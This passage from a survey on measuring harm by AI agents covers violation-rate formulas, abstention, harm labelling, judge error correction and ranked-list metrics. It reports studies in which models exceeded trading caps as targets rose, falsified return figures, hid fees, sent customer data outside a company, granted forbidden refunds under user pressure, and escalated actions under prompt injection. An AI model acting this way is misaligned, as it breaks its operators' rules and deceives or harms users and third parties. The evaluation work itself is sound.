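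Ling and colleagues tested eight models from five developers. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate, at 8.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 10.7%. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, had the highest, at 40.6%. The researchers do not report a score for how well each agent did its job, so readers can't calculate the correlation between violation rate and capability. But they can compare GPT-5.4 with its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini.

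| Model | Rule violations | Deception | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17.8% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 27.1% | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.3% | 26.7% | 28.6% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 21.9% |
| o3-mini | 28.7% | 28.1% | 39.3% | 17.7% |
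| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% | 22.9% | 57.0% | 35.4% |

GPT-5.4 broke numerical rules and discriminated far less often than GPT-5.4-mini, but it misused private information just as often. GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate in every category except privacy, where it had the highest. A privacy violation here means using information without authorization for the task, such as basing a recommendation on a client's transaction history. An agent that is good at spotting relevant details may be more likely to use them, though the study didn't test this. Privacy accounts for only 12% of the cases, so GLM-5's overall rate of 8.5% largely hides the problem.

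The source of the pressure also mattered. In one set of cases, the agent advises investors and could falsify information, for example by matching a competitor's inflated figure for past returns. When nobody asked for a false figure, Qwen2.5-7B falsified information in 31% of cases, the lowest rate of the eight models, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for GLM-5. When another person in the scenario pressed for a false figure, Qwen2.5-7B falsified it every time, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 never did. Better models may have learned to recognize an improper request, which doesn't help when the only pressure comes from the agent's own target.

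Ling and colleagues also ran agents with memory for 30 consecutive periods and raised the performance target every ten periods. In single portfolio cases where nobody asked them to exceed the cap, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had each done so 2% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Flash 6%. In the long runs, all three stayed within the cap for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve. In the last ten periods, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded the cap in every decision on which they acted, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 45%. When the target stayed fixed, none of the models exceeded the cap.

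The same models did much better at setting wages. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash never paid less than the legal minimum, even when the cost target required it, but Qwen3-Max paid less than the minimum throughout the last ten periods. So capable agents don't always break limits under pressure, but an evaluator could not have predicted from the single cases which limits GPT-5.4 would keep.

### When an agent does nothing

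An agent that refuses every request will never break a limit. To avoid rewarding this, Ling and colleagues leave cases with no action out of the violation rate:

violation rate = violations / (violations + compliant actions)

They report the share of cases with no action separately. Including those cases when calculating the rate of harm can make it much lower. In one set of cases, an agent with a revenue target designs an offer for customers and decides which fees to disclose. GLM-5 took no action in 77% of them. It hid a fee in 8% of all cases, but in 36% of the cases where it acted.

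This convention can also be unfair to an agent that is right to decline. When users explicitly asked for a wage below the legal minimum, GLM-5 took no action in 71% of cases and set an illegal wage in 17%, but its violation rate was 57% because the calculation excluded the refusals. Many people would consider refusing an illegal request good behaviour. The rate can also make an agent look safer than it is, if the agent abstains mainly on the cases it would have got wrong.

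In medicine, doing nothing can cause harm. NOHARM included an imaginary model that only reassures the patient. It would have caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any of the real models. Agent C, in the earlier invented example, had no observed harmful runs but left half its tasks unfinished. Whether it is the safest of the three agents depends on what happens to the people whose tasks it doesn't finish.

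### Equal scores, different conduct

Evaluators can also look for harm in the records of ordinary capability tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, including tests of web browsing, programming and customer service. They used language models to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. The behaviours they found included agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

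Kapoor and colleagues also note that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details. But we can't tell from these examples whether more accurate agents cause more or less harm.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compares agents more directly, using 13 models on the airline tasks in τ-bench. Its general score is the share of tasks an agent would complete on all five attempts. It measures harm on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pushing for something the airline's policy forbids, by counting how often the agent gives in and grants an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal general scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

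Thirteen tasks are too few to measure that ratio precisely. The general score also had problems. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Faults like these make it harder to relate capability to harm. Random errors in either measure tend to weaken the observed correlation, so a low correlation may partly reflect a bad benchmark. Two agents with equal scores may also differ in ability in ways that the faulty tasks hid.

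## Deciding what counts as a harmful output and labelling it

If a quality score can't measure harm, the evaluator has to label harm directly. The harm rate then depends on the labelling rules as well as the agent. Two evaluators could report harm rates of 5% and 40% from the same runs simply because the first counted steps and the second counted whole runs.

### Items, steps, runs and users

When an agent returns a list, the evaluator can label each item or, as in AgentDrift, each turn of the conversation. When an agent takes actions, the main options are one label per step, per run or per user.

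Labelling individual steps helps locate a failure, but a sequence can be harmful even when every step looks safe. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches a database, reads customers' emails, saves a working file and sends the result through an external email service. Each step is ordinary, but together they send raw customer data outside the company.

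The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 357 times in total on 40 simulated tasks. They labelled all 100 runs on research and communication tasks as violations, along with 80% of those on data handling, but only 3% to 4% of those on debugging and system administration. They then compared several ways of detecting violations on 72 of the runs, set aside for testing. A language-model judge that looked at one step at a time caught 53% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. Showing it the three most recent actions raised both figures, to 58% and 47%. A monitor that tracked the whole run caught 95% and wrongly flagged 12%.

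That comparison favours the monitor, because the monitor tracks the same variables that define a violation: how sensitive the data is, how powerful the tools are and whether the agent can undo its actions. Under these rules, an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends an email commits a violation even if it removed the personal details first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. A judge that correctly passed such an email would be marked wrong. The 100% figure is doubtful, but the example of the customer emails is still a good reason to judge the run as a whole.

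Evaluators who do count steps need to choose a denominator. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, treat a tool call as harmful if the task's rules don't allow it at that point, such as a transfer of money before authorization. Their measure is:

harmful-call rate = harmful calls / (harmful calls + permitted calls that changed something)

The rate leaves out calls that change nothing, so an agent can't improve it by reading the same file ten times. An agent that does nothing gets a rate of 0. The table shows four of the eight models tested. The last column divides one average by the other, so it only approximates the rate as defined.

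| Model | Harmful calls per run | Calls per run | Approximate share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.72 | 1.9 | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.25 | 4.4 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.05 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.13 | 12.4 | 33% |

Qwen2.5-7B made twice as many harmful calls per run as GPT-4o-mini, yet a smaller share of its calls were harmful. The count per run is more relevant to someone whose bank account the agent is managing, since extra harmless calls don't undo a bad transfer. Qwen2.5-0.5B made the fewest harmful calls, partly because it often stopped early. Many of the calls counted as harmful are breaches of procedure that do little damage. For example, sending the same message three times counts as two harmful calls.

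The harm rate changes again when evaluators count users. If 3% of runs are harmful, as with Agent A, and each user makes 20 requests, about 46% of users will experience at least one harm, assuming harms occur independently. For Agent B, with 0.4% of runs harmful, the figure is about 8%. The run is usually the best default unit because evaluators also score utility by run, but they should keep the step records and user identifiers so that they can recount by step or user later.

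### Binary or graded labels

The simplest labels are "harmful" and "not harmful". Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, argue that this binary obscures partial compliance, where a model gives some of the help it should have refused. They sent harmful requests to eight models, with and without a relevant web page for the model to fetch, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o's grades agreed with a human annotator's almost as well as two annotators agreed with each other (0.74 against 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

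Fetching a page raised the average grade from 1.80 to 2.66. It also raised the share of answers graded 3 or higher from 28.7% to 47.1%, so a binary label with a cut-off at 3 would have revealed the problem too. Grades are more useful than a binary label when answers change without crossing the cut-off. If every answer graded 3 became a 5, the average would rise but the binary rate would stay the same.

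*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) looked for this pattern in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The study grades each run by its worst action on seven levels, from no harmful effect to a chain of increasingly serious actions. For GPT-4o mini, a defence that marks off retrieved text reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the top two levels rose from one to three. With only 50 runs in each condition, the two extra cases could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that the defence makes attacks worse, but they illustrate how a binary label can hide a change in severity.

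A finer scale gives judges more ways to make mistakes. Three language-model judges matched the study's rule-based grades in 86% to 97% of runs, but all three graded every top-level chain of actions two levels too low. They identified the worst single action but missed the escalation. Even so, an evaluator can convert grades into a binary label later, but can't recover grades from binary labels without grading every run again.

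### Harm to whom

Some evaluators apply one general policy to every user. The policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) covers categories such as misinformation, self-harm and hate, and counts only high-severity content as unsafe. For example, it allows news reports and statistics about suicide. This policy suits a public chatbot, but it doesn't cover tasks such as ordering coffee.

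A coffee order can be dangerous for a particular customer. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one test conversation, the user has dairy products in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The researchers think a safe agent would check the cart against the allergy before confirming. One could argue that the user knew about the allergy and made a choice, much like the AgentDrift user who stated a low risk tolerance and then announced a Tesla purchase. Evaluators need to settle such cases in writing before grading begins. For example, they might decide that a stated limit holds until the user waives it for a named item.

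The grader also needs a record of the limit and a category for the breach. The judge in this system could mark only intent, brand voice and personalization, and it filed the allergy case under brand voice. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems across the evaluation, and half of them, including both safety problems, had no matching category.

Harm to people other than the user needs its own label, because an agent can respect every limit its user sets and still send a stranger's medical records to the wrong address. The user's and operator's interests may also conflict, as when Opus 4.5 found a loophole that helped a traveller, possibly at the airline's expense. Separate labels for harm to the user, the operator and third parties at least make such a conflict visible.

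### How much worse is a severe harm?

Severity scales usually consist of ordered categories. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used a World Health Organization scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Its definition of severe harm gives graders specific outcomes to check for, including those that require life-saving treatment and cause major permanent loss of function.

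The categories are ordered, but the distances between them are not defined. Numbering them and taking an average assumes that every step is the same size. *MME-Safety* (2026) rates its test items from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm, and suggests an "Average Harm Severity". Ten items rated 1 would have the same average as nine harmless items and one rated 10.

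Percentage changes in such averages are even harder to interpret. Nawal and colleagues describe the rise from 1.80 to 2.66 as a 47.8% increase in mean harmfulness. If they had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the averages would have been 0.80 and 1.66, an increase of 108%.

Checking a severity scale against human opinion can support the order of its ratings without supporting the distances between them. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, had two language models rate hazards from 1 to 10 and divided the results into four levels, with cut-offs at 4, 7 and 8.5. People agreed with the order of 28 out of 30 pairs of hazards, but the test didn't measure how much worse they thought one hazard was than another.

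An explicit weight makes the assumption easier to examine. Suppose one severe harm counts as much as k minor ones:

weighted harm = minor harms + k × severe harms

In the earlier example, Agent A had 29 minor harms and 1 severe one, and Agent B had 1 minor and 3 severe. If a severe harm counts k times as much as a minor one, their totals are 29 + k and 1 + 3k, which are equal when k = 14.

| k | Agent A | Agent B | More harmful |
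|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | A |
| 5 | 34 | 16 | A |
| 14 | 43 | 43 | Equal |
| 50 | 79 | 151 | B |

With k = 1, every harm counts equally and A looks 7.5 times as harmful as B. But if a minor harm is a note to the wrong colleague and a severe harm is the loss of a customer's records, many people would put k well above 14. B is then the more harmful agent. The evaluator doesn't need an exact value, only a judgment about which side of 14 it falls on. (The difference between one severe harm and three in 1,000 runs could also be chance.)

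The evaluator can weight financial harms by the cost of putting them right. For lost privacy or injury, a range of weights may be the best anyone can justify, and the evaluator should publish the separate counts so that readers can apply their own weights. Grading each run by its worst action, as Owiredu-Ashley does, avoids choosing k, but it gives a run that leaks one document the same grade as a run that leaks ten.

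### What judge errors do to a harm rate

Language models now do much of the labelling, and they make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that a judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Together they determine the rate that the evaluator observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The table gives the expected results for 1,000 runs.

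| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Harmful runs flagged | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Observed harm rate | 4.6% | 2.4% |

A's true rate is 7.5 times B's, but its observed rate is only twice as high. False alarms raise both agents' observed rates by about the same amount, and they make up roughly 85% of B's flags. When harm is rare, a small false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than a fairly large share of missed cases does.

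Real judges can be much worse than this. Nawal and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25% on their models' answers. With a false-positive rate of 25% and the same sensitivity, A and B would appear to have harm rates of 27% and 25%. Their test used harmful requests, though, and the filter might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary ones.

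Error rates also apply only to the unit on which the evaluator measured them. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps will flag about a third of harmless 20-step runs, if its errors are independent and one flagged step is enough to label the whole run harmful.

### Correcting for known errors

If the evaluator knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

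For Agent A, this gives (0.0464 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.03. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. Evaluators estimate those rates from a calibration set, which contains outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

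For rare harms, the calibration set may need to be impractically large. With 200 harmless runs, the standard error of a 2% false-positive rate is about one percentage point, more than twice Agent B's harm rate. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take almost 20,000 runs. Calibration sets are often small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. It estimated the false-positive rate from 94 pairs, of which the judge got three wrong. That gives a rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%. An interval that wide may be tolerable for a common outcome, but it is too wide for estimating a harm rate of 0.4%.

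Lee and colleagues also work out when human labels are more useful on their own than as a calibration set. By their formula, with the error rates in the example, the corrected estimate for B would have about six times the variance of an estimate from the same number of human labels on randomly chosen runs. For A, the two methods are about equally precise. It takes less work to have people check every flagged run, about 46 for A and 24 for B, and then a random sample of the rest to look for harms the judge missed.

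The correction still works if harm is more common in the calibration set than in the test, but it can mislead when comparing two agents because it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ between models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12 and 13 points behind. Because the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, correcting both models with the same error rates widened those gaps to 22 and 33 points.

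This was the study's most extreme case, and it concerned accuracy. But the same could happen with harm if, for example, one agent describes its actions more reassuringly than another. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with the result.

The correction fails when a judge flags harmful and harmless runs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated check that flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No formula can recover a harm rate from those results, because they are all zeros. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 57% of them, but nobody had connected those notes to the check.

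### Comparing judges with simpler metrics

*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests nearly 20 methods of scoring harmful text. It counts an answer to a harmful request as harmful only if the answer is unsafe, relevant and useful. Each request has four harmful answers and eight harmless ones, including refusals, irrelevant text and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a guide" with no guide attached. A method earns half its credit for scoring every harmful answer above the safe ones, and the rest for also scoring them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

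| Method | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own trained classifier | 0.896 |
| ROUGE-1 recall (word overlap with a sample harmful answer) | 0.823 |
| The researchers' own prompt for GPT-4o | 0.786 |
| METEOR (another word-overlap metric) | 0.765 |
| Best existing prompt for GPT-4o | 0.750 |
| Best existing classifier | 0.613 |

Surprisingly, ROUGE, which counts shared words, beat GPT-4o with every existing prompt, and this seems to be mainly because of empty promises. GPT-4o was good at telling harmful answers from refusals, but with one prompt it gave empty promises an average score of 0.96 out of 1, even though the prompt included an instruction to treat them as safe. An empty promise shares few words with a real harmful answer, so its ROUGE score is automatically low.

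The trained classifier's lead may also be partly due to this test. On a separate set of human labels, it agreed with people 82.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the classifier designed for that set.

Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE are a poor substitute for a judge in most agent evaluations. They require a sample harmful answer for every task, and the evaluator still has to choose a cut-off before calculating a harm rate. They also compare only text, so they can't distinguish an agent that deleted a file from one that only claimed to.

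## Scoring a ranked list that contains harmful items

After labelling the items in a list for harm, an evaluator has to choose how the labels affect scoring. The evaluator can give a harmful item no gain, give it a negative gain, or leave the quality score unchanged and calculate a separate harm score. These methods score even very short lists differently.

Suppose a shopping agent can return up to two items from four candidates: a good heater (safe, grade 3), a basic heater (safe, grade 1), a desk fan (grade 0), and a heater that would be grade 3 if its maker hadn't recalled it as a fire risk. The discount matches the earlier heater example, and every ideal list has at most two items.

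### Zero gain

The simplest change to NDCG is to treat a harmful item as irrelevant, as the organisers of the TREC 2014 Web Track did with junk pages and Wu and colleagues did with unsuitable stocks in AgentDrift. The AgentDrift metric, sNDCG, also recalculates the ideal list using safe items only:

sNDCG = DCG counting only safe items / best DCG possible with safe items

| Agent's list | NDCG | sNDCG |
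|---|---|---|
| good, basic | 0.742 | 1.000 |
| good, fan | 0.613 | 0.826 |
| good, recalled | 1.000 | 0.826 |
| fan, good | 0.387 | 0.521 |
| recalled, good | 1.000 | 0.521 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |

sNDCG improves on plain NDCG, which gives a perfect score to both lists containing the recalled heater. But sNDCG gives the same score, 0.826, whether the good heater is followed by a desk fan or by the recalled heater. If the fan or the recalled heater moves to rank 1, ahead of the good heater, the score is 0.521 in both cases. A metric that gives harmful items zero gain falls when a harmful item replaces a useful one but doesn't change when it replaces an irrelevant one, and many lists contain plenty of irrelevant items.

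The design also affects what developers try to fix. *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (Carmel, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Web Track didn't encourage participants to filter out junk. Removing a junk page raised a search engine's score no more than removing any other irrelevant page. In 2014, assessors gave the junk grade to about 4% of the pages they judged.

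The other defect is in the denominator. Wu and colleagues state that sNDCG can never exceed NDCG "by construction", but it does in three rows of the table. Setting unsafe gains to 0 lowers the agent's DCG or leaves it unchanged, but it can lower the ideal DCG by a larger proportion, which raises the score. In a more extreme case, the only candidates are the basic heater and the recalled one, and the agent returns just the basic heater. The ordinary ideal DCG is 3 + 1 × 0.631 = 3.631, so NDCG is 1/3.631, or 0.275. The best safe DCG is 1, so sNDCG is 1.

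A score of 1 is defensible here, since no safe list could have done better. But an evaluator then can't measure how much harm a list contains by subtracting sNDCG from NDCG. The tables in a study of how agents retrieve tools, covered in "Measuring how much harmful material is shown, and to whom", also show sNDCG above NDCG. The error affects AgentDrift's main comparison less, because that comparison divides one sNDCG by another for the same turn, and the error cancels out if both use the same ideal list.

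Dividing by the ordinary ideal DCG would restore the inequality. The best safe list in the table would score 0.742, and its shortfall from 1 would depend on how attractive the harmful candidates were. Neither version gives sensible credit for abstention. If every useful candidate is unsafe, the right answer may be to return nothing, but the best safe DCG is then 0, so sNDCG is undefined.

Giving harmful items zero gain is a reasonable way to measure how much safe, useful material a list offers. An evaluator who needs to know how much harmful material the list contains has to use a different measure.

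### Negative gain

A negative gain makes a harmful item count for less than an irrelevant one. If the recalled heater has a gain of −3, placing it after the good heater gives a DCG of 3 − 3 × 0.631 = 1.107, compared with 3 when the fan comes second. Placing the recalled heater first and the good heater second gives −1.107.

These values are hard to normalise. *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (2020) explains that negative gains make NDCG unbounded, which is probably why widely used software sets them to zero. For example, suppose an agent must rank two harmful items with gains of −1 and −3. The better order puts the milder item first and has a DCG of −2.893, while the worse order has a DCG of −3.631. Dividing each by the ideal of −2.893 gives the better order a score of 1 and the worse order a higher score of 1.26.

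Scores can also become very large in magnitude, because normalization divides by the ideal DCG, which can be close to zero. With gains of 2 and −3, the ideal DCG is only 0.107, and the wrong order scores −16.2. In an average over tasks, that one list would cancel out sixteen perfect ones.

The remedy proposed in the 2020 study is to measure where a list falls between the worst and best possible orders:

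min-max score = (DCG − worst DCG) / (best DCG − worst DCG)

Min-max normalization keeps every score between 0 and 1 as long as the system has to rank all the candidates. Carmel and colleagues show that scores can fall outside this range when the system may withhold some of them. In their example, a good item has a gain of 2 and a harmful item has a gain of −1, so the two possible orders have DCGs of 1.369 and 0.262. A system that returns only the good item has a DCG of 2 and a min-max score of 1.57. A system that returns nothing scores −0.24, below the 0 it would get for returning both items with the harmful one on top.

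How often this matters depends on the number of candidates. Carmel and colleagues trained models to rank product reviews and filter out spam, which made up 21% of the reviews. When they scored the top three results, the min-max score fell outside its range for 15% of products. For customers' questions about products, the figure was 7%. The Web Track data has hundreds of judged pages per topic, and they found no such cases there when scoring 50 results or fewer. An agent choosing from a handful of products has few candidates, so its situation is closer to the reviews than to web search.

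Their own metric, nDCGf, takes the best and worst DCG over every list the system could have returned, including shorter ones and an empty one. The best list leaves out all harmful items, and the worst contains no useful ones. Here are the heater lists again, with two penalties for the recalled heater.

| Agent's list | nDCGf, penalty −3 | nDCGf, penalty −10 |
|---|---|---|
| good, basic | 1.000 | 1.000 |
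| good, fan | 0.905 | 0.954 |
| good, recalled | 0.619 | 0.491 |
| fan, good | 0.738 | 0.872 |
| recalled, good | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| nothing | 0.452 | 0.734 |

Unlike sNDCG, nDCGf gives credit for abstention, and the amount depends on the candidates. An empty list scores 1 if all the candidates are harmful and 0 if there are useful candidates but no harmful ones. This is an advantage because 17% of questions in the data on customers' questions had only unacceptable answers, so the best response was to show none.

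Good items can still compensate for harmful ones, though. Recommending the good heater and the fire risk scores higher than recommending nothing if the penalty is −3, but lower if it is −10. The break-even penalty is −3/0.631, or about −4.75, and the formula does not determine which side of it the evaluator should choose. Carmel and colleagues used −10 in their experiments, where the best grades were between 2 and 4, to reflect users' intolerance of forbidden results, but they did not test that figure against users' opinions. They did find that nDCGf was more stable, sensitive and reliable than ordinary NDCG on the Web Track data, but all the metrics used the same DCG values, so this is evidence for the normalisation and not for the size of the penalty.

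Even a penalty of −10 can be too small in a longer list. Four grade-3 items followed by a harmful item at rank 5 have a DCG of 7.68 − 3.87 = 3.82, which is higher than the DCG of a single grade-3 item. This is partly because the discount reduces the penalty at rank 5 by more than 60%.

The evaluator would need a penalty of about −20 to make every list of five with a harmful item score below an empty list, and about −45 for lists of ten. Penalties that large make safe lists hard to tell apart by score. In the table, the gap between the two best lists shrinks from 0.095 to 0.046 as the penalty goes from −3 to −10.

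Negative gains are most useful for tuning a system that has to decide both what to show and what to withhold, because tuning usually needs a single target. They suit harms that people would accept in exchange for more useful results, such as an occasional spam review. They are hard to defend for a fire risk, because they can let enough good heaters in the list make up for a dangerous one.

### Compatibility with helpful and harmful lists

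Scoring help and harm separately avoids having to choose a penalty for harmful items. In the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a series of tests for search engines that answer medical questions, the organisers did this with a measure called compatibility.

Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, define compatibility as a list's similarity to an ideal list. Assessors sort the items into levels, and an ideal list has everything from the top level, then everything from the next, and so on. The order within a level doesn't matter, so there can be millions of ideal lists, and the measure uses whichever is closest to the actual one. For similarity, Clarke and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which compares the top d items of both lists at every depth d:

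overlap score = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d − 1) × (items in both top-d lists / d)

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, represents how far down the list a reader is likely to go. Nobody has to decide how many grade-1 items a grade-3 item is worth, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen had found so hard to justify. In ordinary use, however, the two measures rank systems in much the same order. When Clarke and colleagues calculated both from the same grades for 42 search systems, the rankings agreed closely (above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is an identical order).

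The ideal lists leave out both irrelevant items and spam, so a single compatibility score can't distinguish between them, just as a metric that gives both zero gain can't. The track's organisers therefore used two orderings, one of helpful pages and one of harmful pages. One question in 2021 was whether an ankle brace helps to heal Achilles tendonitis. The organisers had evidence that it doesn't, so they counted a page recommending the brace as harmful and a page advising against it as helpful. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the best entries have high compatibility with the helpful ordering and low compatibility with the harmful one.

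For the heater lists, the helpful ideal is the good heater followed by the basic one, and the harmful ideal is just the recalled heater. With p = 0.8, the scores are:

| Agent's list | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful − harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, basic | 0.605 | 0 | 0.605 |
| good, fan | 0.402 | 0 | 0.402 |
| good, recalled | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| fan, good | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| recalled, good | 0.202 | 0.402 | −0.200 |
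| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores now distinguish the fan from the recalled heater, because the harmful score rises only for the heater. The harmful score depends on how many harmful candidates the task contains. By this formula, ranking the only harmful candidate first scores 0.402, and a task with more harmful candidates could produce a higher score. A harmful score of 0.15 therefore doesn't mean that 15% of the results were harmful.

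### Subtracting harm from help

Track participants often see the two scores combined as help minus harm, which again lets helpful items offset harmful ones. In the heater table, the good heater followed by the fire risk gets 0.200, and the fan followed by the good heater gets 0.202. These scores are nearly equal, even though the first list is high on both help and harm and the second is low on both.

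The same happened with real search engines. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (Zhang, Naderi and colleagues, 2022) compares the team's seven entries with the best automatic entries from other teams. Each entry is one system's complete set of rankings, with scores averaged over 35 questions.

| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Helpful − harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest difference | 0.195 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
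| Their most helpful | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.041 |
| Highest helpful score | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.034 |
| Their least harmful | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Lowest harmful score | 0.006 | 0.022 | −0.016 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.122 | 0.144 | −0.022 |

The top two entries differ by only 0.002 after subtraction, which could easily be chance with 35 questions, but the winner's harmful score is 61% higher. The next two are also nearly equal, though one has more than twice the other's harmful score. At the bottom, an entry that found almost nothing helpful or harmful scores nearly the same as a baseline that was more harmful than helpful.

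Subtracting the harm score from the help score correctly orders systems that are about equally helpful but differ in harm, as Zhang, Naderi and colleagues note. But it assumes that one point of help offsets one point of harm, and a patient deciding whether to take a drug might not agree. Publishing both scores lets readers decide how much weight to give each.

The track's results also give some practical evidence against assigning harmful pages zero gain. The organisers calculated an NDCG that gave credit only to pages that were useful, correct and credible, so a misleading page received no credit. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) describes 13 entries to that year's main ranking task, in which the questions concerned COVID-19. All 13 beat the median on this NDCG and on the helpful score but were worse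 than the median on the harmful score. The most harmful of them had an NDCG of 0.472, against a median of 0.331, and a harmful score of 0.149, about twice the median of 0.075.

When harm is subtracted from help, that entry also scores higher than their least harmful entry (0.266 compared with 0.257), even though its harmful score is 80% higher.

A year later, a system that was worse on both counts scored higher on the same NDCG metric. Schlicht, Magnossão de Paula and Rosso (2021), in *UPV at TREC Health Misinformation Track 2021*, compared the official baseline with their own version of the same word-matching method, which searched a smaller set of pages.

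| System | NDCG (useful, correct and credible) | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 0.381 | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| Their version | 0.332 | 0.134 | 0.104 |

Their version was slightly more helpful and much less harmful, but an evaluator using NDCG would have chosen the baseline. (Zhang, Naderi and colleagues give the baseline's helpful score as 0.122, which doesn't change the comparison.) The two measures may partly disagree because they weight pages far down the list differently, but NDCG also could not reflect the drop in harm.

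### Averaging several aspects

Another approach is to score each aspect of quality and average the results. *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists* (2017) proposed measures that combine relevance with credibility and tested them against eight properties such measures should have. The experiments gave the two aspects equal weight, and assessors were told to judge each independently of the other.

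TREC's organisers used the convex aggregating measure, which scores usefulness, correctness and credibility separately and then averages them. Of the 13 Copenhagen entries, the three with the highest averages also scored highest for harmful results. One of them was a plain relevance ranking that made no attempt to remove misinformation. Chaves Lima and colleagues suggest that this entry did well because its usefulness score was much higher than its other two scores and so dominated the average.

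Some of these measures also have normalisation problems. *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (2022) describes one that can exceed 1, the score a perfect system should get. Another can give a perfect score to a list with no relevant or credible documents, because it compares the list with a rearrangement of itself instead of with the best list available. As with sNDCG, readers need to know what the ideal list contained to interpret the score.

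Averages of this kind suit aspects that make a result better or worse by degrees, such as relevance and readability. A page from an obscure source may score low for credibility and still give good advice, so a low credibility score does not necessarily mean that a page is harmful.

### Counting violations separately in SafeCRS

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) applies separate scores to systems that recommend films and games in conversation. Whether an item is harmful depends on the user. In one example, a user with a severe phobia of firearms asks for a film in which a woman fights monsters, for an eight-year-old girl. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but violates the limit on firearms, and *Coraline* is a better choice.

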